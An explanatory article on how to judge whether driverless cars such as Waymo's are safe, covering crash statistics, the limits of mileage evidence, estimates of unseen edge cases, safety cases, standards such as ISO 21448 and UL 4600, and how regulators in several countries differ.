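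Judging reports one by one is slow and somewhat subjective. Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow, and the institute's president, David Harkey, said current data could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but it could not calculate crash rates for them because Waymo was the only American operator that published its driverless mileage. Baidu's total for China isn't a sound basis for a rate either, since it may include trips with a safety driver.

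Jang compares the mix of crash types because the mileage data are missing. For all operators combined, single-vehicle crashes and left turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes than they do for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but there were so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly one in two. A favourable mix can't show that a company's cars crash rarely, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became ten times as common.

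### Do the miles support a claim about deaths?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their test also requires that there be no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to the end of 2024, but there have been some since. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash that September in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit him.

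Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes the driver didn't cause, so a fair comparison has to count these two crashes. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. If these were the only two fatal Waymo crashes by the end of June, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under a tenth of the national rate to more than double it.

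The comparison is also crude. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, and it divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle. But a death in a crash between a Waymo and another car is divided by Waymo's miles alone, which makes Waymo look worse. Waymo corrects for this in its own comparisons by counting crashed vehicles in both rates. It doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference.

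So the mileage doesn't yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo's supporters can reasonably argue that a 95% fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, since most fatal crashes have the same causes as serious ones. That assumes the cars have no rare, unusually deadly way of failing. Critics of driverless cars worry about such failures, so the statistics on serious injuries can't settle the question. If the true death rate is a fifth of the human one, Waymo could probably show it at around 580 million miles, which it would reach about 18 months from June at its current pace.

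### What an average hides

Waymo's results combine all its driverless miles, across many versions of its software. They are weak evidence of how safe a new release is, such as the one in August 2025 that made some cars drive past school buses. By the 3/n rule, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in under four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, and the company would have replaced the software by then.

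The average also gives the most weight to places where the cars have driven longest. Waymo operates in 15 markets, but its comparison covers only five, none of which has much snow. The comparison leaves out freeways because, according to Waymo, its cars have driven too few miles on them.

Crash counts leave out some harms. The Arizona Daily Star found no Phoenix incident linked to freeway construction in the federal data, even though six Waymos had driven into closed construction zones there in April. Nobody was hit, so there was no crash to report. The counts also leave out an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because of a stranded robotaxi. The Waymo that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica is included, but only as one minor injury, the same as a driver with a sore neck.

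The formula 3/n assumes that each mile is a separate trial, which is roughly right for a burst tyre or a jaywalker but not for events that affect many cars at once. A fleet of 4,000 cars can drive 200 million miles in a year and still experience only one winter and perhaps no earthquake. For an event that affects the whole city, the number of years matters more than the number of miles. Five years without a major earthquake only puts the 95% upper limit on the earthquake rate at 0.6 a year, however large the fleet was, and does not show how the cars would behave during one.

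Driverless cars may also change who is harmed. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a deliberately extreme example, in which driverless cars replace all human drivers and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that, despite the 30,000 lives saved. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that a lower total isn't enough. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that Britain's Law Commission has also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

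One remedy is to keep separate statistics for separate conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's operating conditions by features such as rain, wind and time of day, and estimate the chance of failure in each combination. Where data is scarce, the estimate stays visibly uncertain. When they applied this to software that detects people and vehicles, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. But somebody has to choose the categories, so the method won't reveal a weakness that depends on a feature nobody recorded.

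### Fewer crashes, but still brittle

A driverless fleet can outperform human drivers overall and still handle unusual situations badly. Suppose the fleet and human drivers each cover 100 million miles. For each group, 10,000 of those miles involve floods, closed lanes and other strange situations, and the rest are ordinary.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in ordinary driving | 380 | 60 |
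| Crashes in strange situations | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 381 | 80 |

The fleet has 79% fewer crashes than human drivers, although it is 20 times as likely to crash when something strange happens. Both sides of the public argument could honestly cite these figures. A passenger choosing a taxi on an ordinary day should take the driverless one. A fire chief planning for a flood should worry about the fleet, and so should anyone moving it to a city where strange situations are more common. If strange situations made up 0.3% of the miles instead of 0.01%, the fleet would have about 660 crashes and the human drivers about 409.

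Waymo's real record can't look like this for any situation that is both common and dangerous, because the crashes would show up in its totals. But those totals don't rule out poor performance in situations that are very rare or have so far ended without a collision.

### Estimating the surprises still to come

A log of past surprises contains some information about the ones nobody has met yet. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to use such information for codebreaking, which Good published in 1953. If a company sorts its surprises into types, the chance that the next surprise is of a completely new type is roughly

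N₁ / N

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the total number of surprises.

Suppose a fleet has logged 500 surprises. (All the figures here are invented.)

| How often the type has occurred | Number of types | Number of surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 25 | 50 |
| Three times or more | 45 | 390 |
| Total | 130 | 500 |

The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is 60/500, or 12%, give or take about four percentage points. The estimate works because 60 of the 500 surprises in the log are the only ones of their type. If one surprise were removed from the log at random, there would be a 12% chance that the remaining 499 included no others like it, so it would have been new. The chance is about the same for the next real surprise. If the fleet meets 40 surprises a week, about five will be of types it has never seen.

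The estimate depends heavily on how the company sorts the events in its log into types. If it groups a sofa, a mattress and a ladder in the road as "object in road" instead of counting them as three types, fewer types will have occurred only once, and the estimate will fall without any improvement in the cars. The types should be narrow enough that a car that handles one example can be expected to handle the next.

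The method also assumes that future surprises come from the same source as past ones, which stops being true when the fleet moves onto freeways or the software changes. It can't count surprises that the car failed to notice and nobody reported. The 12% refers only to how often new types occur and doesn't distinguish harmless ones from deadly ones. Even so, the figure would be useful for a regulator to request, particularly if an outsider sorted the surprises into types.

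### The heavy tail

Developers usually improve a car by driving it, finding failures and fixing them. Koopman (2018) used two examples in a presentation to show that this may work very well or hardly at all. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find. The Good-Turing row in the table follows from his figures.

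| | A few types of surprise | A great many types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types found | Almost all | About 1% |
| Good-Turing estimate of new types | Close to 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

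If there are many types of rare event, the developers make about a thousand repairs and the car is only 1% better, because each repair removes a type that probably wouldn't have happened again for 100 billion miles. The two cars would have had identical safety records throughout the test, but their Good-Turing estimates would differ.

Statisticians call a distribution with a long tail of this kind heavy-tailed. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could make simple drive-and-fix development unworkable. Real traffic presumably lies between his two extremes. In some heavy-tailed distributions, the share of surprises that are new falls with the square root of the miles driven, so each halving requires quadrupling the total miles driven.

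Waymo's record doesn't show which kind of tail its cars face. Its reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million. That could mean the remaining problems are hard to fix, or that the cars kept improving while the company moved them into harder places. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are ordinary front-to-rear collisions, and in many of them the other driver probably failed to stop.

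Waymo responds to doubts about unusual situations by pointing out that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. The company argues that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if the cars couldn't handle many of the challenges that people face. This is convincing for situations that a fleet meets every week, but not for a type that occurs once in 100 billion miles, because failing at it every time would not visibly change the crash rate.

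Developers have a better reply, which is that one repair can fix several types of surprise. Koopman's example assumes that each repair removes only one. If fixing the response to a fallen ladder also fixes the response to sofas, mattresses and 47 other objects, a thousand such repairs will cover half of his 100,000 types and double the distance between surprises. If each repair covers only ten types, the distance rises by just 11%. The disagreement is therefore about how many types each repair covers, which the published tests of learned driving haven't measured. Koopman accepts the principle in his paper, where he recommends using observed events to work out whole classes of unusual situation.

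A car can also survive a surprise without a specific fix for it, for example by stopping and asking for help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero", though he wants companies to be more serious about whether it works. If a surprise occurs once every million miles and one in ten injures somebody, surprises add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the human rate of 3.77. A fleet could therefore keep an excellent average without ever having a fix for every kind of surprise. The calculation would change greatly if a single surprise could injure people in 50 cars on the same evening.

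## Safety cases, standards and regulators

Mileage is weak evidence about rare events, so a company that claims its cars will handle them has to give reasons as well as statistics. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail record these reasons in a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

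A claim in a safety case is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the car stops at red lights". Evidence might be a test result, a design document or a record from the road. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often by splitting the claim into smaller ones. A recent version of the method, Assurance 2.0, adds "defeaters", specific doubts that would make the argument fail if they were true. The company must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk, the risk that remains after the company has dealt with all the hazards it knows about.

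### A safety case for closed roads

Suppose a company claims that its car responds safely to temporary road closures. The company first has to define "safely", for example as staying out of the closed area, not hitting anyone and not obstructing the workers. A short safety case might then have four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a closure in time to stop before it | Detection distances at 500 recorded closures | Crews mark closures with cones, signs or barriers | An officer may close a road with only a patrol car |
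| The car stays out of any closure it detects | Simulations with the cones in different places | No other rule outranks staying out | Avoiding another hazard may rank higher |
| The car treats the road as closed until someone reopens it | Tests in which lorries hide the cones or the officer | The signs of a closure stay in place | Tape may fall while the road is still closed |
| If the car can't find a way round, it stops out of the way and gets help | Waiting times for remote assistance | Few cars need help at once | One large closure may trap 50 cars |

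The argument is that a car which does all four things has responded safely. Setting the argument out like this lets people outside the company criticise it. A highway patrol officer who knows nothing about software could read the first assumption and object that she often holds back traffic without using cones.

An unforeseen event can make one of the safety case's assumptions false. A traffic break, for example, makes the first assumption false, because the patrol cars themselves close the road. The car might pass every test in the table and still drive past the patrol cars, because all the tests used cones, signs or barriers.

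An event can also reveal a missing sub-claim. All four sub-claims assume that the car approaches the closure from outside, but a crew may close the road around a car that is already there. According to Waymo, an officer in Phoenix nearly did this when he strung tape in front of a waiting car. A car inside the tape has to get out safely, and no sub-claim covers that. A missing sub-claim is harder to spot than a false assumption because the table contains nothing for a reviewer to question.

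If the company is 95% sure of each sub-claim, and the doubts are independent, it can be about 81% sure of all four. If there is also a 10% chance that the list omits something important, its confidence in the main claim falls to 73%. More testing might make it 99% sure of each sub-claim, which would raise its confidence in the main claim to 86%. Even perfect tests of the four sub-claims could not raise that confidence above 90%, because the list might still be incomplete.

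Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of such an omission. A car is passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car is going too fast to stop because its designers never specified that its surroundings include hidden areas where people may be. Once the designers add hidden areas to the specification, they can derive further requirements, such as labelling those areas in the training data. The same omission would be dangerous in a car with hand-written rules.

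### What the standards require

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and it sets out a process for developers to follow. As Hodge and colleagues summarise it, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk and plan their tests. They then test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones. They must show that the residual risk is below an acceptable level.

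The standard therefore doesn't require a company to find every unknown hazard, which would be impossible. Hodge and colleagues link the standard to the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company keeps reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under this principle, a company should write a rule against passing patrol cars that weave across the road, because the rule costs little and could prevent a fatal crash. The company probably needn't fit a new sensor to every car to prevent one scraped bumper a decade. Most decisions fall between these two examples, and the principle doesn't set a value for an avoided injury.

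UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, concentrates on the safety case. Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires the company to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but doesn't prescribe particular road tests or a maximum crash rate. It gives long lists of topics and pitfalls to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true once the vehicle is in service.

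For the closed-road case, the company might claim that its cars enter no more than one in every 10,000 closures they pass. A fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week should then record no more than about one entry every ten weeks. Suppose it records three in one week. If the claim is true and the entries are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 6,500. If the entries aren't independent, the cars probably share a fault. Either way, the company should reopen the safety case, even though nobody has been hurt and the crash statistics haven't changed.

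An indicator like this requires a count of the closures the cars passed, which Waymo has not published. The indicator also has to match the safety claim it is used to support. A European Commission paper from October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, tested more general indicators on a large set of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. But it would rate a robotaxi alone in a closed freeway lane as very safe, because nothing is close ahead of it.

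ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, brings earlier standards together. According to Chen and colleagues, it extends the ISO standard on electrical and electronic faults to vehicles without a driver to fall back on, and it includes the principles of ISO 21448. Developers who follow it must therefore also search for unknown hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. According to Hodge and colleagues, it requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to expose gaps in their data and models, but does not prescribe a method.

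### When a set of scenarios is complete

Much of the evidence in such a safety case comes from scenario-based testing. Engineers first describe a situation in words, such as "a crew has closed the right-hand lane with cones". They then turn the description into ranges of numbers, such as cones 5 to 40 metres apart and approach speeds of 25 to 65 mph, and estimate how common each value is. Finally, they pick exact conditions for each test, such as cones 40 metres apart and an approach speed of 65 mph at dusk.

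Engineers can fairly easily show that the tests cover the ranges. If they describe closures by six features with five values each, a simulator can run all 15,625 combinations. But 100% coverage applies only to the features the engineers chose. If none of the six describes a moving patrol car, the tests provide no evidence about traffic breaks.

Engineers can partly check the scenario set by comparing it with closures they did not use to build it. Suppose the fleet passes another 300 closures and the set already describes every one. By the 3/n rule used for miles without a death, probably no more than about 1% of closures fall outside the set. A fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week could still meet ten that the set does not describe. The check also misses any closure that nobody noticed, and engineers have to start it again when the fleet moves to another city.

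Nobody can prove that a scenario set is complete, because the proof would need a list of everything that can happen, but developers can provide evidence that their sets are improving. Hodge and colleagues use a program to generate scenarios and group them by how the robot performed, which helps engineers find the condition that several failures share. The engineers can then record that condition in the safety case and trace it back to the tests.

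### Looking for what the argument omits

Chen and colleagues try to make omissions less likely by giving engineers systematic prompts. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then consider six factors at each stage: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For road closures, an engineer might ask under "people" whether remote staff can recognise a traffic break, and under "measurement" whether simulated cones look like real ones in the rain.

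The six factors come from quality control in factories. They can only prompt questions, so a team could consider all six and still miss traffic breaks if it had never heard of them. But considering the factors takes little effort and could well help a team catch omissions that seem obvious only afterwards. The seven researchers, one of whom works for Wayve, try the method on an end-to-end driving system.

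Other researchers doubt that the traditional safety case suits AI at all. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that it relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Some of their points about AI in general apply less to cars. For example, they worry that an outside supplier may change a model without the user's knowledge, but a robotaxi company usually controls its own updates. Even so, each update can invalidate evidence from the previous version, as Waymo's August 2025 release did before the school-bus recall.

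Nolte and colleagues blame the open world more than AI, because the developers of any driverless car have to make assumptions about that world. They recommend checking those assumptions once the cars are in service. If one proves false and the risk is higher than the company thought, the company should reassess the system and, in severe cases, take the fleet off the road until it fixes the problem.

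### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Their writers begin with the conclusion that the system is safe, then look for evidence to support it. They may do this without meaning to mislead, since people tend to notice evidence that fits their beliefs and overlook the rest.

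Her concern has a precedent in the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Nimrods had flown for over 30 years, and the aircraft had a safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had left about 40% of the hazards open. A robotaxi company with a good record over hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same assumption.

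Leveson prefers to start by asking how a system could cause harm. In her method, STPA, engineers examine each command in a system and identify when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or mistime it. For a car stopped at a closed junction, the command "move off" is dangerous while a lorry hides the officer. An engineer could find that case without waiting for a crash. Hodge and colleagues note that STPA can generate very many scenarios, only a small portion of them edge cases, so a company still has to choose which to test.

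Defeaters help by making the writers of a safety case look for reasons the system might be unsafe, but somebody has to think of them. The company's engineers might think of faded cones or heavy rain but not of a traffic break, which a patrol officer would suggest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias remains a problem in Assurance 2.0. They also report that companies sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made.

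Leveson's objection is strong against a safety case that the company writes and judges by itself. It is much weaker if outsiders can add doubts to the case and the company must answer them before expanding its service. The table of sub-claims is useful mainly because it gives critics specific statements to challenge.

### What regulators ask for, and when

Whether outsiders can judge a safety case depends on the regulator. As of December 2026, the main regulatory systems differ most in what a company must show before it deploys driverless cars.

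| | Before deployment | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No required evidence about unforeseen events | Investigations and recalls |
| California | Permits in stages, for a stated ODD | Police notices, and limits on the permit or its suspension |
| UN rules | A safety case, audits and tests | Reports to the authorities and a revised list of hazards |
| Britain | Authorisation under national safety principles | Official investigations and penalties |
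| China | Local permits, with a national standard on the way | Suspension of the service |

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and none yet covers how an ADS drives. The government mostly acts after something goes wrong, as it did over the school buses and closed lanes. Recalls deal with real failures and can reach every affected car, and the filings have provided much of what the public knows about why Waymo's software failed. But a recall can address an unforeseen event only after someone has encountered it.

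Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones, emergency crews and remote assistance, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. A binding rule would be harder to write. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A maximum braking distance meets that test much more easily than an argument about unknown events.

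Congress has considered two bills. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require federal safety standards by September 2027, and it advanced by 12 votes to 11 in a House committee in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would also stop states from banning driverless vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*.

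A House committee advanced the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The version in committee would require manufacturers to show through a safety case that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* says the case would have to include a hazard analysis and a list of abilities, such as recognising school buses and emergency vehicles. The list would cover foreseen events, so the hazard analysis would have to deal with unforeseen ones.

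California demands more before deployment. A company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer a public service, and it has to state the ODD. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The notices are useful because they record dangerous behaviour that didn't cause a crash. The state can also act quickly. In November it barred driverless Waymos from freeways, though only after the cars had entered closed lanes.

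The UN rules come closest to requiring evidence about unforeseen events in advance. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in two forms in June 2026. The United States and China supported Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which doesn't oblige countries to accept one another's approvals. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under an older agreement that does oblige its members to accept them. Neither the United States nor China belongs to that agreement, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

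Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The June vote under that agreement was unanimous, so the regulation seems unlikely to fail.

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case. It must then monitor the vehicles in service, report safety problems and use them to revise its list of hazards. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley adds that the rules set no numerical performance requirements.

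This flexibility suits events that nobody can list, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. Guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules. In September, Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contained requirements with no assessment method and assessment methods with no requirement. Britain has also raised the possibility of new requirements for what a car should do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, which would have been relevant during San Francisco's power cut.

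Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles that will bring authorised vehicles to at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Companies will need authorisation before deployment, and official inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The detailed rules will determine how much evidence a company must give about unknown hazards.

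In China, companies have needed local permission to run robotaxis. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), an article on the state-run site China.org.cn, reports that a mandatory national standard was complete and awaiting approval in June. The standard includes minimum safety levels and standardised test scenarios. A Chinese representative told a UN meeting that the country's rules build on the UN draft and add more detail. Standard scenarios make results easier to compare, but companies can train for them, so passing them is weak evidence of how a car will handle events outside the set.

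### How safe is safe enough

Regulators also differ on what a safety case should prove. The American lorry bill compares driverless lorries with human-driven ones. The UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and the manufacturer must also show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

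Koopman argues that a lower crash total isn't enough to show that a fleet is safe. A fleet could achieve one while repeatedly passing school buses illegally, because most of those offences injure nobody. He and William Widen propose in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle should have to respect several limits at once, including legal and ethical ones, to count as safe. The average crash rate would then be only one of the claims in a safety case, and a good rate couldn't make up for a failure on school buses.

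Developers can object that strict limits would also lead to deaths. If Waymo's cars really are in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, taking them all off the road until they can handle every closure would lead to injuries that they would have prevented. This is a serious objection to banning a whole fleet, but a regulator can instead restrict the operational design domain (ODD), as California did when it let the cars keep driving on the city streets where they have their best record.
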